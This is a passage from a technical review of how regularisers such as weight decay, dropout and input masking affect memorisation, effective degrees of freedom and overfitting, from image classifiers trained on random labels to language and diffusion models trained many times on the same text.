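R = E[maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

where the σᵢ are random signs. R equals 1 if the set contains a matching function for every pattern of signs, and it is close to zero if hardly any pattern has a good match. Standard bounds limit the gap between training and test error to roughly R, so at R = 1 they allow any test error at all.

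The random-label test comes close to measuring R directly for the functions that training can reach. Inception with weight decay still fit random labels, so its R must be close to 1. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues this by contradiction. If the reachable functions formed a simple set, the gap between training and test error would be small even for random labels. Test error is high because random labels can't be predicted, so training error would have to be high too, but it was almost zero.

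Zhang and colleagues also proved that even small networks have enough capacity for this. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any n targets on n distinct inputs with d components each. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose a direction a such that the numbers a·xᵢ all differ, and sort the examples by them.
2. Give every hidden unit the same incoming weights a but a different offset bⱼ, so that the first offset lies below all the numbers and each later one lies between two neighbours. Unit j then outputs zero for the first j − 1 examples and a positive number for the rest.
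3. Solve for the outgoing weights one example at a time. The first example depends only on the first weight, the second on the first two, and so on.

For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, which have 2,352 values each, this takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has. The proof shows that a network can represent such solutions, and the experiment shows that ordinary gradient descent finds them.

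A similar objection applies to uniform stability, which bounds how much a training procedure's result can change when one example changes. The bound has to hold for every data set, including one with random labels, where the gap between training and test error is large. Effective degrees of freedom also measure a response to changed targets, but they average it over targets that vary around the true means of one problem. A network can therefore have few degrees of freedom on real data and many on random labels.

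The experiment does not refute the claim that weight decay or dropout makes the fitted network simpler, because it shows only that a procedure can produce complex functions when fitting the labels requires them, not that it does so when the labels follow a pattern. The AlexNet results partly support the older view, because the weight decay that stopped the network from learning random labels improved its accuracy with true ones. Batch normalisation may explain why weight decay did not stop Inception from learning random labels, since decay cannot directly restrict the function in normalised layers. But the fully connected networks had no such layers and still learned the random labels.

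### Memorising noise at different strengths

Zhang and colleagues tested each regulariser at only one strength, either on or off. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues varied the strengths to find out whether a regulariser can hinder the learning of noise without harming the learning of real data. They tried dropout and input corruption rates from 0 to 0.9, Gaussian input noise with standard deviations up to 5, Gaussian noise in the hidden layers, and weight decay from 0 to 1. They also combined dropout with adversarial training, which trains the network on images slightly altered to mislead it.

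At each regularisation strength, they trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random labels and another with the true labels. They then plotted the first network's training accuracy against the second's validation accuracy. A flat curve means a setting can reduce memorisation without lowering validation accuracy on the true labels.

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, at a suitable rate, made random labels much harder to learn without reducing validation accuracy on real ones. It did this better than the other regularisers they compared, especially when combined with adversarial training. They show the differences between regularisers only as curves, without listing accuracies, so the finding is more a ranking than a measurement of how much the regularisers differ.

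Comparing trade-offs avoids a problem with Gao and Jojic's sweeps, where the apparent strength of each setting depended on the range tested. The comparison still puts weight decay at a disadvantage. Arpit and colleagues' network had batch normalisation in every layer except the last, so weight decay could directly restrict the function only through the output layer, a limit that did not apply to dropout.

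The experiment also does not show whether dropout prevents memorisation or only delays it. Arpit and colleagues write that regularisers control the speed at which networks memorise, and a network that has not learned the noise by the end of training might do so later. Because the random and true labels were used to train separate networks, the results also do not show how much dropout changed the network that learned the true labels.

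In the same paper, Arpit and colleagues examined fitted complexity more directly by searching for tiny changes to the pixels of validation images that would change the network's answer. The share of images for which they found such a change indicates how densely class boundaries fill the space around the data. This share was higher for networks trained on random labels or random images than for those trained on real data. When only some of the labels were random, validation accuracy peaked before the network had learned the random ones, and the share then rose sharply as it learned them. The same architecture therefore produced a simpler or a more complex function depending on the labels and the length of training.

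On MNIST, networks had to be larger to reach the best validation accuracy when the data set contained noisy examples, so limiting capacity was not the best response to noise either. Arpit and colleagues suggest that a larger network can fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the others. They found no such relationship between noise and network size with random labels on CIFAR-10.

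### Wrong labels in real data

Later work mostly uses datasets in which only some labels are wrong, so that the network has both a pattern to learn and noise to memorise. Moderate dropout does not reliably prevent memorisation. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that a small residual network with standard dropout could still fit the mislabelled examples when 10% of labels were wrong. The paper's alternative reserves some neurons for particular training examples and removes those neurons at test time. This confined most of the memorisation to the reserved neurons.

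*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) studies networks that have memorised wrong labels but still carry information about the correct classes in their hidden layers. In preliminary tests, a dropout rate of 0.2 hardly changed how well a separate classifier could recover the correct classes from those layers.

Stronger regularisation does reduce memorisation in larger models. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests with a vision transformer on ImageNet, again with 10% of labels wrong. The researchers measured how well an extra output could learn random labels from the network's features, and how many wrong labels the network itself had learned. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing all lowered the first measure, which agreed well with the second. Weight decay could push both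 close to 0%. But a network that had learned nothing would also score close to 0%, so these two measures alone don't show whether the reduced memorisation is worth any loss of useful learning.

The best strength of weight decay depends on the amount of data. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines generative models that sometimes copy their training data instead of producing new examples. With 3,200 training examples, light weight decay led to frequent copying in wide networks, and a suitable amount of decay prevented it. With 10,000 examples, copying was less of a risk, and strong decay made the models worse.

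The form of the penalty also matters. Andriianov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on partly wrong labels and penalized the change from the pre-trained weights, using either their low-rank penalty or an L2 penalty. The low-rank penalty gave higher average accuracy on every data set and at every noise level, by up to 4.6 points when the noise was strongest.

### Why the classical measure cannot rank these networks

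A model that fits every training target exactly has n degrees of freedom in the classical sense, where n is the number of training examples. Zhang and colleagues' networks come close to this on CIFAR-10. They could learn almost any labels, so they would presumably also have fit the true labels after small changes to them. By this measure, a fully connected network with 52% test accuracy and an Inception network with 86% are equally complex, as are networks with and without weight decay.

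The classical measure concerns new targets at the training inputs, where an interpolating model's expected squared error is always 2σ², half from noise in the new target and half from noise copied from the training target. At new inputs, the error can come close to σ² if the model is well behaved between the training points. The classical measure does not capture this, and neither do the label-perturbation estimates of Gao and Jojic and of Zhou and Landsittel, because they also measure the response at the training inputs.

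Weight norm is not an adequate substitute measure of complexity, because a model with a larger norm can have a lower test error. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, using the solution with the smallest norm and no penalty, and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with wavelets (small wave-shaped filters) halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Adding an L2 penalty did not improve either model. On CIFAR-10, a similar method with random convolutional features had a test error of 17%, which an L2 penalty lowered to 15%.

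### Degrees of freedom at new inputs

Patil and colleagues keep the classical comparison with least squares on d features, but they measure optimism at new inputs instead of at the training inputs. This optimism is the expected error on new examples minus the expected training error.

The reference model is least squares on d normally distributed features, with a target that really is linear in them. Its training error is σ²(1 − d/n) and its error on new examples is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). The optimism is the difference:

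σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

To score any other procedure, one measures its optimism and solves for d. The result always lies between 0 and n − 1.

Interpolating models now get different scores depending on how well they generalize. With 100 samples and zero training error, an error of 1.5σ² on new examples gives about 50 degrees of freedom, 3σ² gives 69 and 11σ² gives 90. No interpolating model can score below about 38, because its error on new examples is at least σ². In large samples the minimum is 0.38n, so a model that fits every noisy target still counts as fairly complex.

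The measure has two versions. The first, which Patil and colleagues call emergent degrees of freedom, uses the model's actual error, including any error from bias. The second, the intrinsic version, is in effect a random-label test with a graded result. It replaces the targets with pure noise during both training and testing, so it captures only the tendency to overfit.

Patil and colleagues' main example is a simulation with 100 samples and up to 300 features, in which test error shows double descent. The target combines a linear function, a smaller non-linear part and noise. They add the features with the largest coefficients first. Once there are more than 100 features, many solutions fit the data exactly, and they choose the one with the shortest coefficient vector. Classical degrees of freedom rise to 100 and stay there, while intrinsic degrees of freedom rise until there are 100 features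 and then fall.

The features in the simulation are slightly correlated. For uncorrelated ones the intrinsic values are easy to calculate, because the excess error of the shortest solution on pure noise is σ²n/(p − n − 1) when the number of features p exceeds n + 1:

| Features | Classical degrees of freedom | Intrinsic degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 110 | 100 | 91 |
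| 150 | 100 | 69 |
| 200 | 100 | 58 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 |

By this measure, the model with 300 features is as complex as one with 50. Extra features let the minimum-norm solution spread the noise over many small coefficients, whose effects largely cancel at a new input. In Patil and colleagues' simulation, the best predictor had more than 100 features but relatively few degrees of freedom by the same measure.

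### Ridge regression at new inputs

Although a larger λ always lowers the intrinsic degrees of freedom of ridge regression, the emergent ones can rise and fall, as Patil and colleagues found in simulations with 300 features and either 200 or 500 samples. A relation that becomes exact in large samples explains why:

training error ≈ (1 − df/n)² × error on new examples

Here df is the classical number. The optimism is therefore the error on new examples times 1 − (1 − df/n)². Raising λ always shrinks that factor, but it can raise the error by adding bias. Suppose df falls from 50% to 40% of n. The factor then falls from 0.75 to 0.64, so the optimism increases if the error on new examples rises by more than 17%.

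Patil and colleagues also proved that ridge regression always has at least as many emergent as intrinsic degrees of freedom, because its bias is on average at least as large at new inputs as at the training inputs. So whether an L2 penalty always simplifies even a linear model depends on whether bias counts as complexity. A more complex model can also predict better. In one simulation with a linear target, well-tuned ridge regression had more emergent degrees of freedom than well-tuned nearest neighbours and smaller prediction errors.

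### A measure based on smoothing

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) introduced a measure of effective complexity based on the squared weights that predictions give to the training targets. Jeffares and colleagues later extended it to neural networks. In linear regression with more features than samples, the measure stays equal to the number of samples for training inputs but falls for test inputs as features are added. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the measure for test inputs, the double descent curves for linear regression, decision trees and boosting became ordinary U-shapes.

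Curth and colleagues' measure reflects only the variance of the predictions, while Patil and colleagues' measure also takes the training error into account. In the example with uncorrelated features, Curth and colleagues' measure at new inputs is about 102 for least squares on 50 features and only 50 for the interpolating model with 300 features. Patil and colleagues' intrinsic measure is 50 for both, because the larger model has a lower error on new examples but also a training error of zero.

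Nobody appears to have applied either measure to networks trained with dropout or input corruption. Patil and colleagues tested ridge regression, the lasso, nearest neighbours, random forests and regression on random features. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and Jeffares and colleagues varied only the width in their double-descent experiment.

Patil and colleagues' measure would take little extra work to compute for a regression network. It requires the training error with all units on and clean inputs, the error on new data, and an estimate of the noise variance, for which they suggest using the error of the best available model. The intrinsic version would require training on pure noise at each dropout rate. Lengerich and colleagues trained dropout networks on pure noise, but they measured interactions between inputs instead of optimism. Classifiers would need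 a new definition, since the measure relies on squared error. The error rate could not replace squared error in the intrinsic version, because every classifier is at chance on new random labels, however smooth or erratic its outputs are.

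## Language models trained once or many times on the same text

Developers usually train large language models on so much text that each passage is used only once. This leaves little overfitting for weight decay, dropout or input corruption to reduce. But text is becoming scarce relative to computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on training quadruples. Several groups have therefore studied models trained on the same text dozens or hundreds of times, and these models do overfit.

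### Why a single pass leaves little to overfit

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. During the first pass, the weights at any step depend only on earlier batches. Apart from duplicated passages, the next batch is therefore as new to the model as test text, and the loss on it, measured before the update, matches the test loss on average. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on the text, so the training loss can fall below the test loss.

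The finished model may still predict its training text better than new text. By the same reasoning as AIC, the gap in loss per token is roughly df/n, where n is the number of training tokens. If every parameter counted as one degree of freedom, the gap would be 0.05 for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.007 for one trained on 140. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 200 million tokens has seven parameters per token, which gives it far more capacity to memorise.

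Han and colleagues measured optimism as the gap between a finished model's loss on validation text and its average loss on the text it had trained on. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the gap shrank steadily as weight decay increased. Weight decay can therefore reduce optimism even when the gap is already small. Most other studies report only validation loss, which is the training loss plus this gap. Nobody appears to have measured degrees of freedom in these models.

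### Weight decay in a single pass

In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with and without weight decay, either once on 96 billion different tokens or 96 times on the same 1 billion tokens. All the models had 1 billion parameters. Some were autoregressive, and others were masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens.

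In the single pass, weight decay did not help either type of model. Without it, training converged faster, but the weights grew larger, which can cause rounding errors. For example, between 128 and 256, the common training number format bf16 can represent only whole numbers.

Han and colleagues found that the best decay coefficient ω depends on the length of training and on how one judges the result:

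| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best ω for validation loss | Best ω after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Longer training favoured weaker decay. Ni and colleagues' single pass used 96 tokens per parameter, so the lack of benefit there fits the trend.

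In the longest training run, raising the weight decay ω from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 1.0 increased validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and then to 2.706. Yet both models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. A linear classifier could also identify the sentiment or topic of a text more easily from their internal representations, which Han and colleagues suggest gives fine-tuning a better starting point. Lower-rank attention and reduced overfitting are other possible explanations.

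Much of the effect of weight decay in a single pass over the text may be unrelated to overfitting. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* that weight decay acts mainly as a second learning rate by controlling the size of updates relative to the weights, as it does in normalised image classifiers.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* proposes letting the decay fade as the learning rate falls. It multiplies the usual fraction αₜω, where αₜ is the learning rate at step t, by αₜ/α_max:

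θₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ²ω/α_max)θₜ − αₜUₜ

where α_max is the peak learning rate and Uₜ is the optimiser's update. Once the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak, scaled decay removes a hundredth of its peak fraction instead of a tenth. In the largest test, a model with 932 million parameters trained on up to 196 billion tokens. With scaled decay it reached a validation loss of 2.675 in 264,000 steps, compared with 374,000 for ordinary decay.

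Constant weight decay shrinks the weights away from the minimum of the loss. Ridge regression uses the same shrinkage to lower the degrees of freedom, but *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* treats it as an error to remove, arguing that overfitting is unlikely when data points far outnumber weights. If the learning rate falls towards zero at a suitable pace, gradient descent with scaled decay converges to the minimum of a simple bowl-shaped loss. In linear regression, it would therefore end at ordinary least squares with all p degrees of freedom, and any benefit from the decay would have to come from the path that training takes.

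### Weight decay on repeated text

Weight decay mattered much more when Ni and colleagues trained models on the same 1 billion tokens 96 times. Removing it made the autoregressive model's validation loss and benchmark scores much worse. The diffusion model was largely unaffected, although weight decay still improved its final results.

Kim and colleagues looked for the best decay in autoregressive models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text. They began with the common setting of ω = 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. Even so, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned the weight decay as well:

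| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes | Best ω | Fraction of each weight removed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.24% |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.48% |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.32% |

The last column is αω at the peak learning rate, following PyTorch's convention. The best ω quadruples from the smallest model to the largest, but αω rises by only a third because the larger models use a lower learning rate. With ω = 0.1 and the same learning rates, weight decay would remove only 0.01–0.03% of each weight per step.

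With this tuning, larger models were always better. Their validation loss followed the curve

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 3.78 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest.

These results are hard to explain by step size alone. Kim and colleagues had already tuned the learning rate at ω = 0.1, and the larger models still overfit. If weight decay were just another learning rate, that tuning should have given more of the benefit. But weight decay also affects how quickly the influence of the initial weights fades, so the two settings are not fully interchangeable, and the comparison doesn't prove that stronger decay made the fitted function simpler.

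Averaging several models can reduce the amount of weight decay each one needs. Kim and colleagues trained copies of the 300-million-parameter model with different random seeds and averaged their scores before converting them to probabilities. They estimated that, with the settings that were best for a single model, the loss would approach 3.34 as the number of copies grew. Weaker decay and more passes over the text lowered this estimate to 3.27, although each copy then overfit more.

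### Dropout in a single pass

BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used a dropout rate of 0.1, but more recent open models such as LLaMA are not reported to use it. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout helps when a model trains on the text only once. They trained BERT on 10 billion tokens of web text with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They trained autoregressive Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters at rates of 0 and 0.3.

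The models without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions after fine-tuning but only marginally better on the inference test MNLI. In a further test of the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, averaged over three runs.

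One likely reason is that, as in linear regression, the shrinkage from dropout doesn't fade with more data, so it still biases the model when there is little overfitting to reduce. But Mori and Mignacco had shown that dropout can help two-layer networks even when no example repeats, so the outcome was not certain in advance.

MEND, which changes a stored fact by adjusting the model's weights, also succeeded more often on models trained without dropout. A method that edits internal representations worked about equally well with or without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. They did not look for such copies, but the idea agrees with the theory of linear networks, in which dropout spreads a function over more hidden units.

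### Early dropout

Dropout can also help a network that fits its training data too poorly. Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) that using dropout only at the start of training could lower the final training loss of image classifiers. They attributed this to dropout making the gradients from different batches point in more similar directions. If dropout worked by limiting how closely a network can follow its targets, one would expect it to raise the training loss instead.

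Liu, Bauer and Manning tried the same idea on Pythia models. They used dropout for the first 35% of training and then switched it off, but the models still did worse than those trained without it. This suggests that early dropout isn't a general remedy for underfitting. It doesn't contradict the earlier result, because they tested only one schedule and a single pass over text differs considerably from training an image classifier.

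### Dropout on repeated text

*One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first pass over the data and raising the rate with each further pass. Liu, Bauer and Manning similarly turned dropout on when they fine-tuned every BERT model, including those pre-trained without it, because fine-tuning went over the data two or three times.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested dropout over many more passes. They trained a 600-million-parameter autoregressive model 120 times on 3 billion tokens. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks, along with the accuracy on one of them, LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage:

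| Training | Average | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no dropout | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| Weight decay 0.5, no dropout | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| Weight decay 0.1, dropout 0.1 | 51.3% | 56.6% |

The dropout in the last row acted on the feed-forward layers. A rate of 0.3 also worked well, but 0.5 was too high. Nearly half of the total improvement from dropout came from LAMBADA.

The table doesn't show that dropout is better than weight decay on repeated text, because Gao and colleagues tried decay coefficients only up to 0.5, where their results were still improving. Kim and colleagues found that a coefficient of 3.2 worked best for a model of the same size, although they used less text and fewer passes.

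### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion turns input corruption into the main training task. For each passage, a training step has four parts:

1. Draw a masking rate r at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask symbol with probability r.
3. Predict the original tokens at the masked positions, using the unmasked tokens on both sides.
4. Divide the loss by r, so that lightly masked passages count as much as heavily masked ones.

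BERT is trained much like a masked diffusion model, but with a fixed masking rate. The diffusion model trains at every rate, so it can generate text by starting with only mask symbols and filling them in over several steps.

Diffusion models learn inefficiently in a single pass over the data, but with enough repetition they can overtake autoregressive models. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each type on between 25 and 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model had a validation loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which compared the two on identical data and hardware, the autoregressive model began to overfit after about 14,000 steps,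 while the diffusion model was still improving at 20,000.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also estimated how much repeated text is worth. If a model makes E passes over a text, their formula equates this to a single pass over a fresh text that is longer by a factor of

1 + R(1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

The constant R was about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 passes over a text are worth one pass over about 31 times as much fresh text for an autoregressive model and 91 times as much for a diffusion model. In the formula, extra passes never do harm, so it cannot describe the later stage in which validation loss rises.

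Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar advantage for diffusion in models with 1 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 500 million different tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. When they repeated 1 billion tokens 96 times, enlarging the autoregressive model to 8 billion parameters made it worse, while enlarging the diffusion model improved it. But they estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as much training computation to reach its best performance.

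Diffusion models do eventually overfit. In their work on training such models, Ni and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 20,000 runs and found that the number of passes before validation loss rises is roughly proportional to

U^0.39/N^0.55

where U is the number of different tokens and N the number of parameters. Ten times as much text therefore allows about 2.5 times as many passes, while a model ten times as large can make only 28% as many. The formula predicts about 260 passes for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens, but it tends to overestimate the number.

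### Is masking the reason?

A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, so a diffusion model rarely trains on the same prediction problem twice, whereas an autoregressive model repeats the same L problems on every pass. Diffusion models also learn to predict tokens in any order and use more computation, so the variety of masks may not be the only reason for their advantage. Several groups added masking to autoregressive models to isolate its effect.

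Gao and colleagues gave an autoregressive model the same randomly masked inputs as a diffusion model but kept the usual next-token loss. During 120 passes through the training text, the two models had nearly identical validation losses, and their average benchmark accuracies were 47.9% and 48.1%. Gao and colleagues concluded that masking accounts for most of diffusion's advantage. A masking ratio of 0.1 did not completely prevent overfitting, but 0.3 did.

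Other results were less favourable. In the *Super Data Learners* experiments, Ni and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of an autoregressive model's input tokens. Masking 10% worked best, but the model still performed much worse than diffusion models, and very high rates ruined its performance. Dropout also helped but did not close the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no benefit from masking tokens or from attention dropout at rates of 0.25 to 0.75.

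Differences in masking may explain some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues drew a new masking rate for each passage, so the model still trained on some nearly intact passages. Ni and colleagues fixed the rate for a whole run. Prabhudesai and colleagues hid tokens by blocking attention to them instead of inserting a mask symbol. Their attention dropout rate was also much higher than the rate of 0.1 that stopped validation loss from rising in Gao and colleagues' model.

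Prabhudesai and colleagues had more success with varied token orders. They trained autoregressive models with 278 million parameters on the normal order and up to 15 random rearrangements. Each added order lowered validation loss and delayed overfitting. With all 16 orders, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion models, which supports their view that learning to predict in many orders is what matters.

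Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared more kinds of corruption. They trained an autoregressive model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens and recorded its lowest validation loss:

| Input corruption | Lowest validation loss | Passes to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 15% masked | 3.910 | 28 |
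| 30% masked | 3.923 | 40 |
| 5% replaced with random tokens | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% replaced with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |

Random replacement worked better than masking at the same rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that a mask symbol shows which information is missing, whereas with a wrong token the model has to infer from context which tokens are reliable. But Ni and colleagues found masking far better than random replacement in diffusion training.

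Reversing half of the passages also lowered the loss to 3.910. Combining light random replacement, reversal and occasional prediction of tokens further ahead gave the lowest loss, 3.805. Rearranging passages so that the model fills in the middle helped little, perhaps because the format differs too much from ordinary prediction.

### Masking after weight decay is tuned

All these comparisons of masking used weak weight decay by the standards of repeated text. The coefficient was usually 0.1, and Chen and colleagues used 0.033. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, asked whether diffusion would keep its advantage with stronger decay. These are their validation losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens:

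| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Stronger weight decay removed the diffusion models' advantage. The two kinds of model also had comparable losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Xu and colleagues conclude that the autoregressive models had done worse earlier largely because they were not regularised enough.

The table doesn't show that autoregressive models are now better. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound, so its true loss may be below 3.48. Xu and colleagues also tuned the strong decay, learning rate and number of passes together for the autoregressive model, then applied the same decay to diffusion. Some of the autoregressive model's improvement may therefore come from the other settings, and diffusion might improve further with its own tuning.

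They next tested whether masking still helps a well-regularised autoregressive model. At each step, the model predicted the next tokens of an intact passage and of a randomly masked copy:

total loss = loss on intact text + c × loss on masked text

where c is an adjustable weight. This lowered validation loss at every size they tried, and for every one of five random seeds. The gain rose from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On a collection consisting mostly of computer code, the gains were between 0.008 and 0.020.

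Masking and weight decay therefore have overlapping effects but aren't interchangeable. At ω = 0.1, the diffusion model's loss was 0.28 lower than the autoregressive model's, but with strong weight decay, masking lowered the loss by at most about 0.03. Xu and colleagues estimate that this smaller gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. This masking requires an extra pass through the network at each training step, but not when the finished model generates text.

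Their explanation resembles Hinton's argument about co-adaptation. In a simplified model of text, each passage contains accidental details that identify it and general clues that also apply to other passages. A large model can fit repeated text by memorising the details. Masking makes any particular detail unreliable, so the model has to rely more on the general clues. The theory predicts that larger models benefit more from masking, which agrees with the experiments.

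### When validation loss and accuracy disagree

Validation loss can rise while a model continues to improve at tasks. In Gao and colleagues' unregularised model, the loss began to rise after about 28 passes, but benchmark accuracy started to fall only after about 84. In the *Super Data Learners* experiments, Ni and colleagues traced this to the difference between absolute and relative probabilities. A model gets a multiple-choice question right if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. If the loss on the correct answer rises from 3.0 to 3.5 and the loss on a wrong one rises from 3.2 to 4.0, the model gives both answers a lower probability but favours the correct one more strongly.

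Ni and colleagues studied an autoregressive model trained for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. The gap between its losses on correct and incorrect answers kept widening after validation loss started to rise. They suggest that repetition makes the model overconfident about some tokens, and that log-loss penalises this overconfidence heavily.

Benchmark scores can mislead too, especially for small models. Xu and colleagues report that masking raised accuracy by 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and by 2.2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, although validation loss fell by only 0.03. Prabhudesai and colleagues' best models with 100 million tokens scored 46% and 49% on BoolQ, where guessing gives 50%. At this scale, a large change in score may reflect a change in how often the model answers "yes" more than a better understanding of the text.
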